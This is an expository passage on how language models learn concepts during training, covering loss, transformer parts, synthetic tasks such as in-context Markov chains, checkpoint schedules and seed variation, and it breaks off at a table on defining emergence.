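# How language models acquire concepts during training: experiments on synthetic tasks and analysis of checkpoints

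## Concepts, capabilities and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by predicting it. Through many small adjustments, it learns from examples things that nobody programmed into it, such as the rule that plural nouns take plural verbs or the procedure for carrying a digit in addition. Researchers who study this process try to establish when a model acquires a given concept and why it does so at that point. Some train small models on artificial tasks they design, while others examine copies of ordinary language models saved at many points in training.

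### Training by prediction

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The text itself supplies the right answers, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, since the correct next token is whichever one follows in the training data. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and training works to lower the average over all T positions:

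L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(next token | all tokens before it)

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and if the probability is one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6 nats. A model that gives each of the 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability has a loss of about 10.8 nats, which is roughly where training begins.

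A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. In each training step, the training program runs a batch of text through the model and computes the average loss. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that loss, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. This method is called gradient descent, and a large model goes through many thousands of steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step, and anyone who has it can test the model as it was at that step.

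A seed is the random number that fixes a training run's starting weights, the order of its data, or both. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce models that behave differently. Naomi Saphra, who researches how language models are trained, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that small events early in training can push a model in a direction from which it cannot recover. A finding from one run may therefore not hold for others.

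### The parts of a transformer

Most of the models in this field are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. The running total is the residual stream, and every part of the model reads from it and writes back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as two additions (they leave out a rescaling step):

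h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention is the part of the model that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors computed at that position and every earlier one. The comparisons produce positive weights that sum to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head uses these weights to average another set of vectors, called values, from the same positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. For example, when the model is choosing between "is" and "are", a head with most of its weight on the subject of the sentence can bring over the information that the subject is plural.

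The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a larger number of units, applies a nonlinear function to each and compresses the result back to the original size. Researchers have often traced factual recall to these layers, though their role overlaps with that of attention.

### Concepts and capabilities

A concept is a property or rule in the data that a model can represent and use, such as plural number or "the larger of two countries". Barez and colleagues define the word more broadly, as any reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow that models may contain concepts humans have no name for. In practice, nearly everyone studies named concepts, because tests exist only for those.

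A capability is the ability to do a task that needs one or more concepts, including on cases the model did not see in training. One task in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which needs two concepts, the "-ing" form and upper case. A model that had only memorized the pair "run" and "RUNNING" would pass on that verb but fail on others, so it would not have the capability.

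Three tools recur throughout this research. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen concept from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on a given input. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that responds to one recognisable pattern. Patching means replacing part of a model's internal activity with that of another run, input or checkpoint, to test what that part causes. This causal test matters because a probe can succeed on information that is present in the activations but plays no part in the model's predictions, as Kendiukhov (2025) points out in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*.

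### How a smooth loss hides a sudden change

The obvious way to follow training is to plot the loss, and for large models the curve is mostly smooth. A model can still learn some things abruptly, as an invented example shows.

Suppose the training text contains worked sums, and one token in every thousand is the last digit of an answer. A model that cannot add can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the ten digits, which gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, on each of those tokens. If the model learns to add between step 20,000 and step 21,000, its accuracy on those digits rises from 10% to nearly 100%, and its loss on them falls almost to zero. Averaged over all tokens, the loss falls by only 2.3/1,000, or 0.0023 nats. If the total loss fell from 3.00 to 2.95 over the same thousand steps, through slight gains everywhere, addition would account for less than a twentieth of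 the fall. Sampling noise alone would hide a change this small. If single-token losses have a standard deviation of about 3 nats, the average over a batch of a million independent tokens has a standard deviation of 0.003 nats.

The overall loss can decline smoothly even when a model learns each subtask in a sudden jump. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker showing which subtask it belonged to. Each subtask used three particular bits, and the network had to answer whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the overall loss declined smoothly.

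Suppose the k-th most common skill matters on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant (0.4 in the experiment), and each skill lowers the loss on its own examples by the same amount. After the network has learned the n most common skills, the loss still to be removed is proportional to the sum of those shares over all k greater than n. That sum is approximately proportional to n^−α, so the loss falls smoothly as n grows, even though each skill's contribution to it disappears all at once.

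Ordinary text is messier. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and found some tokens on which the loss dropped abruptly at one size. On most tokens it improved at several sizes, presumably because several skills contribute to the same prediction. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, met the same difficulty in a model they trained to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their individual loss curves separated the digit positions in the answer, but not the examples that required carrying. The team found those only when they also split each change in loss according to the direction in which the weights had moved. Breaking up the average therefore helps, but the loss on a single example can still hide a sudden change, because it too can combine the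 effects of several skills.

### Reasons to study training

Most research on the internals of language models starts after training has ended. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue for a science of training. They object that research on trained models explains why a model gave a certain output on a certain input, but not why it developed that behaviour.

Liu and colleagues used training checkpoints to find the order in which language models learned 91 small tasks. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The team defined a task's point of emergence as the first checkpoint at which a model's accuracy on it passed a fixed threshold. Copying emerged first, then many simple operations on strings of letters, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean identical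 order. This agreement broke down when the team instead dated each task by when a model reached a set fraction of its own best score.

Causes are harder to infer from a finished network, because the structures that stand out may be left over from earlier in training. In image classifiers, some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that performance improved when researchers kept such neurons from developing during training, which suggests that the network doesn't need them. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* compares such structures to the human tailbone. Patching a finished model can show that a part matters now, but not that the capability arose because the part formed. Testing that requires interfering with the part's formation, as researchers have done with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of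 the current token and predict the token that followed it.

A capability may also take shape before any test of the model's output detects it. The best-known case is grokking, in which accuracy on unseen cases jumps long after the model has memorised its training cases, although the general solution was developing in the weights before the jump. Something similar may hold for single concepts in ordinary models. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They measured how strongly the gradients of the prediction loss aligned with the directions that carry each concept. This alignment generally reached its first peak at or before the point where probe scores rose fastest. That is still far from a forecast, and Barez and colleagues caution that nearly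 all results of this kind are retrospective, because researchers first learn what the finished mechanism looks like and then search for traces of it in earlier checkpoints.

### Artificial tasks and ordinary models

Artificial tasks are useful because researchers write the procedure that generates the data, so they know exactly which concepts it contains and the lowest loss any model could reach. They can withhold chosen combinations from training and test on them later. The models are also small enough to train many times, so researchers can use the variation between seeds as evidence. Biderman and colleagues cite a study that used hundreds of small trained models to link particular attention patterns to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Little of this is possible with natural text. The process that generated it is unknown, as *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) observes, and even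 a comparison between two natural languages mixes the property of interest with differences in vocabulary, sources and amount of data.

Lessons from an artificial task may not apply elsewhere. A simple made-up grammar may leave out whatever makes real language hard. Grokking experiments typically train on small datasets many times over, whereas a large language model may see most of its text about once. Barez and colleagues find no demonstration that the quantitative results carry over.

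Checkpoints of ordinary models remove that worry, since their concepts are the ones people care about, learned in competition with everything else in the text. But researchers have less control over these models, and they can't determine the best possible score or list all the examples that taught a given concept. Liu and colleagues had approximately 20 checkpoints per model to cover up to a trillion tokens of training, so they could see the model before and after each interval but not what happened within it. Developers of proprietary models rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and a second run of the same large model is even rarer. Retraining on altered data would give the strongest evidence about causes, but it is so expensive that few have tried it at realistic scale. Checkpoints are also hard to compare because the directions that represent a concept change during training. *Crosscoding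 Through Time* (2025) addresses this problem with crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features for several checkpoints.

Some researchers combine features of natural and synthetic data. They may rewrite natural text so that only one grammatical property changes, or, as in *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), take meanings from real corpora and express them through artificial grammars. This keeps some of the richness of natural text, though nobody speaks the resulting language.

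### The course of a study

The addition example can illustrate a natural order for combining the two approaches. The researcher begins with a generator of sums in which the frequency of carrying is adjustable, and computes the best score that a model could achieve. The researcher then trains several models with different seeds, saving checkpoints often enough to show when each model starts to add correctly. The researcher looks for the mechanism in the checkpoints around that point, and uses patching to test whether the suspected parts produce the correct sums. A correct explanation should also predict what happens when carrying becomes rarer in the data, which the researcher can check with new runs. The researcher also tests checkpoints from before the model adds correctly for an ability to carry that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. Finally, the researcher turns to saved checkpoints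 of a large language model, where sums are a tiny part of the training text, and uses probes and features to find out whether carrying develops there in the same way.

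## Building a task whose concepts are known

A generator of random sums takes a few lines of code, but its design limits what later experiments can show. A researcher can interpret a plateau in the loss curve only by knowing which simpler rules would also lower the loss, and by how much.

### Requirements

The researcher needs to know the whole process that generates the data, including its randomness. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on sequences whose hidden parameters changed from one sequence to the next. The ideal predictor for such data is given the kind of source and the probability of each parameter setting, but must infer the current setting from the tokens so far. No predictor with the same information has a lower expected loss, so any gap between its expected loss and the model's comes from the model, not from noise in the data. Knowing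 the process also helps researchers separate factors that occur together in natural text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of how misbehaviour learned from narrow training spreads, used data in which researchers could independently vary the similarity of domains, the difficulty of tasks and the content of early training.

A model must not be able to solve the test cases from memory. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, few enough for a network to store every sum, so researchers withhold some pairs from training. If the generator can produce unlimited new cases, they never need to repeat one. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, got a similar effect from a single random process with 30 states. They generated all their training sequences from this process but shuffled the names of the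 states for each sequence. There are more than 10^32 ways to assign the names, so a model gains nothing by memorising which state follows which. Models trained on this data did about as well on unfamiliar processes as models trained on a new process in every sequence.

The researcher should also calculate the loss of each partial solution before training. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers column by column but has not learned to carry. Random units digits produce a carry in 45% of sums, so the model can only narrow the tens digit to two values, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A model that assigns these probabilities has a loss of 0.688 nats on the tens digit, compared with 2.303 for guessing uniformly. A plateau near 0.69 on that digit would therefore suggest that the model has learned to add the columns but not to carry.

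The frequency of each concept should be adjustable, since it is probably one of the main factors that determine when a model learns the concept. *LECAT* (2026) invented categories such as "valins", whose members are poor, and inserted a sentence about them at every hundredth sample of a set of simple children's stories. Changing the interval would change how often the model sees the category without changing the stories.

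Resemblance to real text is the hardest requirement to combine with the others, because the more natural the data is, the less researchers can compute about it. They can check some of the resemblance afterwards by comparing their results with those from real text. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their account of the loss curve on synthetic data with a difficulty distribution they chose, then on models trained on ordinary text. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss on an individual token typically stayed on a plateau, fell over a short interval and settled on a lower plateau. Stepwise learning therefore also occurs outside artificial tasks, although similar curves don't prove that the same mechanism is responsible.

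### The main families of tasks

No family of tasks meets all five requirements equally well, and each leaves out something that matters in language.

| Family | Typical task | Concept it isolates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | Add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime | One exact rule | Uncertainty and competing tasks |
| Markov chains | Predict the next state of an unfamiliar chain | Estimating probabilities from the context | Meaning and distant dependencies |
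| Formal grammars | Close brackets in a permitted order | Nesting and long-range matching | Word meaning and irregular usage |
| Sparse parities | Tell whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones | Finding the relevant inputs | Gradual progress and word order |
| Artificial biographies | Recall an invented person's birthplace | Storing and retrieving facts | Facts that bear on one another |
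| Object-and-attribute data | Produce an unseen combination of colour and shape | Combining independent properties | Syntax and properties that interact |
| Artificial sentences in real text | Use an invented category, or compare two countries | One chosen concept amid ordinary learning | A computable optimum for the whole text |

Small variations within a family of tasks can change the concept a model needs to learn. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares two bracket languages. In the first, pairs of brackets may interleave, so a closing bracket sometimes has several possible partners. In the second, marker tokens next to the brackets identify the partner, so a model can match markers instead of keeping track of open brackets.

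Sparse parities, which Michaud and colleagues used for their 500 subtasks, are an extreme case because knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help when the third decides the answer. A model that has found two bits has the same loss as one that guesses, 0.693 nats, so the height of a plateau doesn't show how far the model has progressed. Markov chains are more convenient because each simpler solution has a different loss.

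### Learning Markov chains in context

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. A table lists these transition probabilities. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers to predict such sequences, each generated from a different table. Memorising a table therefore doesn't help, and the model has to estimate the probabilities from the tokens it has seen so far in the sequence, without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

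Most of the chains had two or three states, and every possible set of transition probabilities was equally likely. Sequences were 100 tokens long. The transformers had two layers of attention and no MLPs, and represented each token with only 16 numbers.

The best strategy is to count pairs. If the current token is i, the model should look at the earlier occurrences of i and count which tokens followed them. With k states, the ideal estimate is

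p(next = j | current = i) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

where c_ij is the number of times j has followed i so far, and N_i is the number of times anything has followed i. The added 1 and k keep the estimate cautious while evidence is scarce. If A has followed A in three cases out of four, a model of a two-state chain should give a further A a probability of 4/6, or 0.67, rather than 0.75.

The two simpler strategies are to give every token the same probability and to count how often each token has appeared in the sequence, ignoring the order.

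Consider a two-state chain in which A follows A with probability 0.9 and A follows B with probability 0.3. The long-run share of A, written π, must reproduce itself from one step to the next:

π = 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π), which gives π = 0.75

After a long context, a model that has estimated these numbers well has one of the following average losses:

- Uniform guesses: ln 2 = 0.693 nats
- Token frequencies: −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562 nats
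- Token pairs: 0.75 × 0.325 + 0.25 × 0.611 = 0.397 nats

In the last line, 0.325 is the unavoidable loss after an A, where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.611 is the loss after a B, where they are 0.3 and 0.7. No model can average below 0.397 nats on this chain. The estimates are less exact in shorter contexts. For two states, this error adds roughly 1/n nats to the pair strategy's loss after n tokens, or about 0.01 after 100.

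If the loss on this chain stays at 0.56 for thousands of steps, the model is probably using token frequencies, but other rules may have similar losses. For example, the next token in this chain repeats the current one 85% of the time. A model that had learned only this repetition rate would have a loss of 0.423 nats, which could be hard to distinguish on a noisy curve from the 0.397 of a model that had learned the pairs. Their predictions would still differ. After a B, the repetition rule gives A a probability of 0.15, pairs give 0.3 and frequencies give 0.75. It is therefore safer to compare the model's full predictions with those of each candidate rule.

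Edelman and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the models' predictions with uniform guesses and with predictions based on token frequencies and token pairs throughout training. This divergence measures the average extra loss from using one set of probabilities when another is correct, and is zero when the two agree. At first the models' predictions were closest to uniform guesses. They soon moved to token frequencies and stayed there for a long time with little improvement. Then the loss dropped quickly and the predictions came to match those based on token pairs. Ten runs with different seeds all followed this course, though the drops came at different steps.

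By the end of training, each position in the first layer had come to attend mainly to the token just before it, and the second layer to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token. Together the two layers count pairs. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it estimates probabilities from all the earlier matches instead of copying from one. Transformers with a single layer never made the second drop. When each token depended on the previous two, models with three heads passed through four stages, while models with one head did not progress beyond counting pairs.

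### Whether the simpler solution causes the delay

To test whether learning token frequencies helps a model learn pairs or distracts it, Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains. At one extreme, A was about as likely after A as after B, so predictions based on frequencies were almost the best possible. At the other, the probabilities of A after A and of A after B added up to roughly one, which makes A and B about equally common over the long run, so frequencies were of little use for prediction. They tested every model on the original mixture of chains. The models trained without a useful frequency signal learned much faster and had no long plateau.

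This is good evidence, but besides removing the distraction, the change in the data also increased the benefit of finding the right solution. Using pairs instead of frequencies lowers the loss by an average of about 0.08 nats across all two-state chains in the original mixture, and by about 0.19 nats across those in which both tokens are equally common. This larger benefit alone could have sped up learning.

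A calculation on a simplified model gives the distraction account some independent support. Edelman and colleagues worked out the first two steps of gradient descent for a model with one set of weights for looking back and another for matching tokens. In the first step, the matching weights begin to move in the right direction, but the look-back weights mostly favour the current position, which pushes the model towards counting frequencies. Looking back by exactly one token gains the most only in the second step. On balanced chains, the leading term behind the early push towards counting frequencies disappears. The simplified model spends little if any time on the frequency solution in practice, so the calculation gives a plausible but unproven account of the transformer's plateau.

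### Why training pauses, and how it gets away

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) showed why gradient descent may stop correcting a model on a plateau even though the model still makes errors. The gradient is an average over sequences of the model's error multiplied by how strongly a small change in each weight would affect its predictions. A model that uses token frequencies correctly makes errors on individual sequences, but they cancel out across sequences that differ only in information the model ignores. If the effect of changing a weight also depends only on token frequencies, the products cancel as well, and the gradient is nearly zero.

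Varre and colleagues proved this for a simplified two-layer transformer, in the limit of very long sequences and very large weights. They also trained it on sequences of 32 tokens in which each token depended on the previous two. At first, both heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly. On the next plateau in the loss, both attended to the previous token. Finally, one head shifted its attention to the token two back, and the loss fell again.

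Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the escape from these plateaus to two weak statistical biases. One is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in one step earlier, so attending to the previous token helps a little even before the second layer can use it properly. The other slightly favours matching in the second layer. Both effects weaken as sequences get longer, which fits the finding of Varre and colleagues that the gradient vanishes in the limit.

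Gibson and colleagues tested the account by resampling the second-to-last token of each sequence, which removes the first bias. As their theory predicted, attention to the previous token then grew with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion to it. The theory also predicts that if the model is scored only on its final prediction, the time before the drop grows roughly as N/ln N, where N is the sequence length. This held for a simplified transformer and a more standard one trained with a basic form of gradient descent, but more elaborate optimisers and ways of encoding position introduced effects the theory does not cover.

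Proofs about this task depend heavily on how training is set up. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer learns chains with longer memory in three phases. First its MLP picks out which earlier tokens matter, then each head in the first layer specialises in one of them, and finally the second attention layer strengthens. But Varre and colleagues point out that in this analysis the parts are trained in stages and the heads start out favouring different positions, so the plateaus of ordinary training do not arise.

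### When the supply of chains is limited

Real training text is finite, and a model can memorise parts of it. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) made memorisation possible in the task by drawing all training sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains. A model can then recognise which chain produced a sequence and recall that chain's probabilities, or it can estimate them from the context as before. Either approach can use single tokens or pairs of tokens, so there are four possible solutions.

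Park and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the context, which preserves their frequencies but destroys the information in pairs, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They also gave the model sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were biased more towards the chains it had trained on than towards a fresh random set, which would indicate recall.

With 128 training chains, error on new chains fell sharply at about step 600 as the model began to estimate from pairs. The error later rose again as the model gradually switched to recall, which gives lower loss on the training chains. Someone who tested only the final checkpoint could conclude that the model had never learned to estimate. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains to learn to estimate from pairs, presumably because its extra capacity made memorising easier.

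Gibson and colleagues repeated the experiment with chains of ten states and found plateaus near the computed losses of the four solutions. With fewer than about 94 training chains, their models went from using frequencies to memorising. With more, they learned to estimate from pairs, but below about 7,000 chains they would eventually return to memorising. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how long that return took, and both thresholds presumably depend on the size of the network. At 94 chains, some of the models trained from 64 seeds on the same kind of data found the pair solution early and the rest still lacked it after 50,000 steps, so a single run could have suggested either result.

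In harder tasks, computed losses can also show that a model has learned only part of the solution. In one of Feder and Urbanke's sources, each of 16 tokens stood for a pair of hidden properties that followed separate chains, and the code linking pairs to tokens changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, a predictor that treated the tokens as one ordinary chain would have an excess loss of 0.124 bits (a bit is 0.693 nats), while the ideal predictor would have 0.038. Two-layer transformers had 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, which suggests that they had missed the hidden structure. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040.

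### How designs fail

The baseline used to judge a model can be wrong even when the data are right. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, found that when each token depends on several earlier ones, trained transformers count exact matches but also give some weight to partial ones. A token marking the start of the sequence can supply the small added counts in the formula for pairs. In short contexts, where exact matches are rare, this approach can beat plain counting. A researcher who compared the model only with plain counts might conclude that it had learned an additional concept when it had only made better use of the same evidence.

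Partial solutions can also have losses too close together to tell apart. As the number of states grows, the long-run frequencies of a random chain become more even, so predicting from token counts gives only a slightly lower loss than guessing uniformly. For chains with more states, Edelman and colleagues had to double the sequence length to 200 before they could see the phase in which the model predicts from token frequencies.

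Shortcuts are harder to anticipate in data that resemble real text. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences comparing countries by area to ordinary text. Larger countries tend to appear more often in text (the correlation between the logarithms of area and frequency is 0.62), so a model can do better than chance by picking the name that appears more often. The researchers could detect this shortcut because some large countries are rarely mentioned. Without such cases in the test questions, the shortcut would look like knowledge of geography. The researchers also asked about every pair in both orders, to distinguish a habit of choosing the first name from a preference for certain countries.

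Leakage between training and test is easy to overlook when the test items look new. A model can predict a fresh sequence from a familiar Markov chain using stored probabilities, so only new chains test whether it can estimate them. Similarly, withholding 27 + 45 achieves little if 45 + 27 stays in the training set. Chan and colleagues trained and tested on the same countries, as happens with real text, and acknowledged that their models could have memorised the comparisons. They therefore ran a further experiment that kept 20% of the pairs out of the artificial training sentences.

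A concept can also be so common that the model learns it before the first checkpoint is saved. Suppose one sequence in a hundred contains the concept and each training step uses 500 sequences. The first thousand steps then include 5,000 examples. If that is enough to learn the concept, a first checkpoint at step 1,000 comes too late to show how the model learned it. In the small models that Chan and colleagues trained, reliance on the more frequent name peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. The checkpoints they studied from OLMo-2, a family of openly released language models, begin at step 1,000, a schedule that would have missed this rise and fall in the small models.

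## Saving checkpoints and dating when a capability appears

Researchers have to decide which training steps to save before they know when anything interesting will happen. They can space checkpoints evenly, for example every 1,000 steps, or logarithmically, so that each saved step is a fixed multiple of the previous one. If they double the step number each time, 18 checkpoints cover steps 1 to 131,072, with nine of them in the first 256 steps. Logarithmic spacing suits early training, when models change fastest, but the last two checkpoints in this example are 65,536 steps apart.

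### Published checkpoints

The Pythia models combine exponentially spaced and evenly spaced checkpoints. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved each model at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000, for a total of 154 checkpoints. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and were trained on the same text in the same order, at about 2.1 million tokens per step. Researchers can also reconstruct the batches to see exactly which text a model was trained on between two checkpoints.

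The evenly spaced checkpoints showed that late in training, after step 65,000, accuracy in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to correlate with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text. A doubling schedule would have had checkpoints at steps 65,536 and 131,072 and none in between.

Pythia's schedule is less helpful for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these form at around 2.5 billion tokens, according to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). That would be near step 1,190 in Pythia, which has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) has better coverage of the period just before induction heads form. For that paper, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained 18 small models for 4,000 steps and saved 73 checkpoints of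 each over 2.1 billion tokens. Pythia has 12 checkpoints over the same number of tokens.

Newer models are often larger and train on far more text, but their checkpoints tend to start later or lie further apart. The earliest OLMo-2 7B checkpoint in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) is from step 1,000, after about 5 billion tokens of training. The OpenEuroLLM project saves checkpoints of Prelude, its 9-billion-parameter multilingual model, every 2,400 steps, or about every 20 billion tokens. Other developers have only begun to release such checkpoints. MBZUAI-IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, announces them for a 7-billion-parameter model on its page *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*. On its page for the 32-billion-parameter version, the institute promises to release them later.

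If the first available checkpoint comes late in training, a pattern that formed earlier can look as if it had always been there. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) compared Pythia with Apertus, whose first available checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 70% of the length of Pythia's entire training. The linguistic patterns under study were already in place in Apertus and mainly changed in relative importance, so only the Pythia checkpoints showed them forming.

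Changes in the training procedure can also produce a jump. Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B*, the model card for a successor to OLMo-2, lists three stages of training with checkpoints from each. The second stage switches to data that includes 20% code and 19% mathematics. If arithmetic improved sharply there, the new data would be an obvious cause. Prelude's published checkpoints all come from a period when the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, was constant. The developers plan to lower it over the final fifth of training, so scores from that final fifth will not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

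Testing every checkpoint is often unnecessary. Course notes from Bau Lab, a group that studies the internals of neural networks, recommend 8 to 15, spaced roughly logarithmically. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. A sensible approach is to start with a coarse selection and then test every available checkpoint around the steps where the score rises. This can still miss a capability that appears and then disappears, as the estimation strategy did in some of the Markov chain models.

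### What the gaps can hide

If a model fails a test at one checkpoint and passes it at the next, the change may have taken the whole interval or a single step. Pythia's checkpoints after step 1,000 are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so calling a change between two of them "abrupt" can only mean that it happened within 2.1 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues describe their checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. At either spacing, a steady improvement over 15 billion tokens could look the same as a jump within 100 million.

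Dating a capability to an interval, such as "between steps 1,000 and 2,000", is more accurate than dating it to the first checkpoint that passes the test. If two capabilities appear in the same interval, researchers can't tell which came first. They need several checkpoints taken while performance is rising to show that a change was gradual, and checkpoints on either side of the change that are close together compared with the rest of training to show that it was sudden.

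The scale of a graph's horizontal axis also affects how sudden a change looks. Suppose accuracy climbs steadily from 10% to 90% between steps 40,000 and 80,000 of a run of 143,000 steps. On a linear axis, the climb takes up 28% of the width. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, it takes up only 6%, so it looks much more sudden.

### Variation between seeds

The same capability may appear at different points in different training runs. To measure this variation, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more versions of each of five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each version had different starting weights and a different arrangement of the training text. Together with the originals, this gave 50 runs, each with 154 checkpoints.

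Overall scores developed similarly across seeds. Most of the improvement on multiple-choice tests came after step 1,000, and only two runs ended with unusual scores, both from 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training. Model size may not have much effect on when abilities appear either. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that Pythia models of different sizes tended to develop the abilities it tested after a similar number of tokens.

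The models' individual answers varied more than their scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. On two sets of science questions, agreement between models trained with different random seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Models with similar scores were therefore getting partly different questions right.

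The random seed alone can determine whether a model acquires a capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one low and one high.

Graphs of "emergent" abilities usually show one run at each model size, so their shape can depend on the random seed. Zhao and colleagues found that scores on a related counting task rose almost in a straight line with model size for one seed but jumped for another. Using the same seed number at every size does not make the points comparable, because the starting weights it produces for one size have no meaningful relation to those for another.

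Suppose that at four increasing model sizes the chance of learning a task is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and that successful runs score 90% while failed runs score 5%. The average over many seeds rises evenly, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But if a researcher trains only one model at each size, the graph has a 54% chance of showing a single clean jump from 5% to 90%. It also has a 39% chance of showing a drop from one size to the next, which might look like a harmful effect of size.

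The addition results followed a similar pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. But essentially no run succeeded below three layers, or below two attention heads per layer, and a cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at that size. Some minimum size seems necessary, but most runs at that minimum still failed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have set it too high.

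Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in language tasks. They trained models on sentences that fit both a structural rule and a word-order rule for forming English questions. When the models had six layers and the training data included a suitable mixture of other sentences, most of the 80 runs produced models that consistently applied the structural rule to new cases, but some produced models that consistently applied the word-order rule.

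They also tested Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. To avoid training from scratch 80 times, they took a finished model, randomised its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, nearly all versions of the smaller model scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the right format. At 10%, the versions split into two clusters, and above 20%, all of them scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence about full training runs because all 80 versions started with most of their weights from the same model.

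These experiments compared model sizes and data mixtures, but averaging over seeds can mislead in the same way when researchers compare checkpoints. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% accuracy, the first at step 2,000, the next at step 3,000 and so on up to step 11,000, their average rises by ten points every thousand steps, although no model improved gradually. Researchers should therefore date the jump in each run separately and report the spread. Part of the spread may come from how soon the model learns the right attention pattern in each run, which researchers can test by supplying the pattern themselves.

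A few seeds may not be enough. If one run in five learns a task, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all fail, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

### Choosing a definition of emergence

Even with closely spaced checkpoints and many seeds, the date assigned to a capability depends on how the researcher defines emergence. The invented scores below are the percentages of correct answers two models give on the same task.

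| Billions of tokens seen | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
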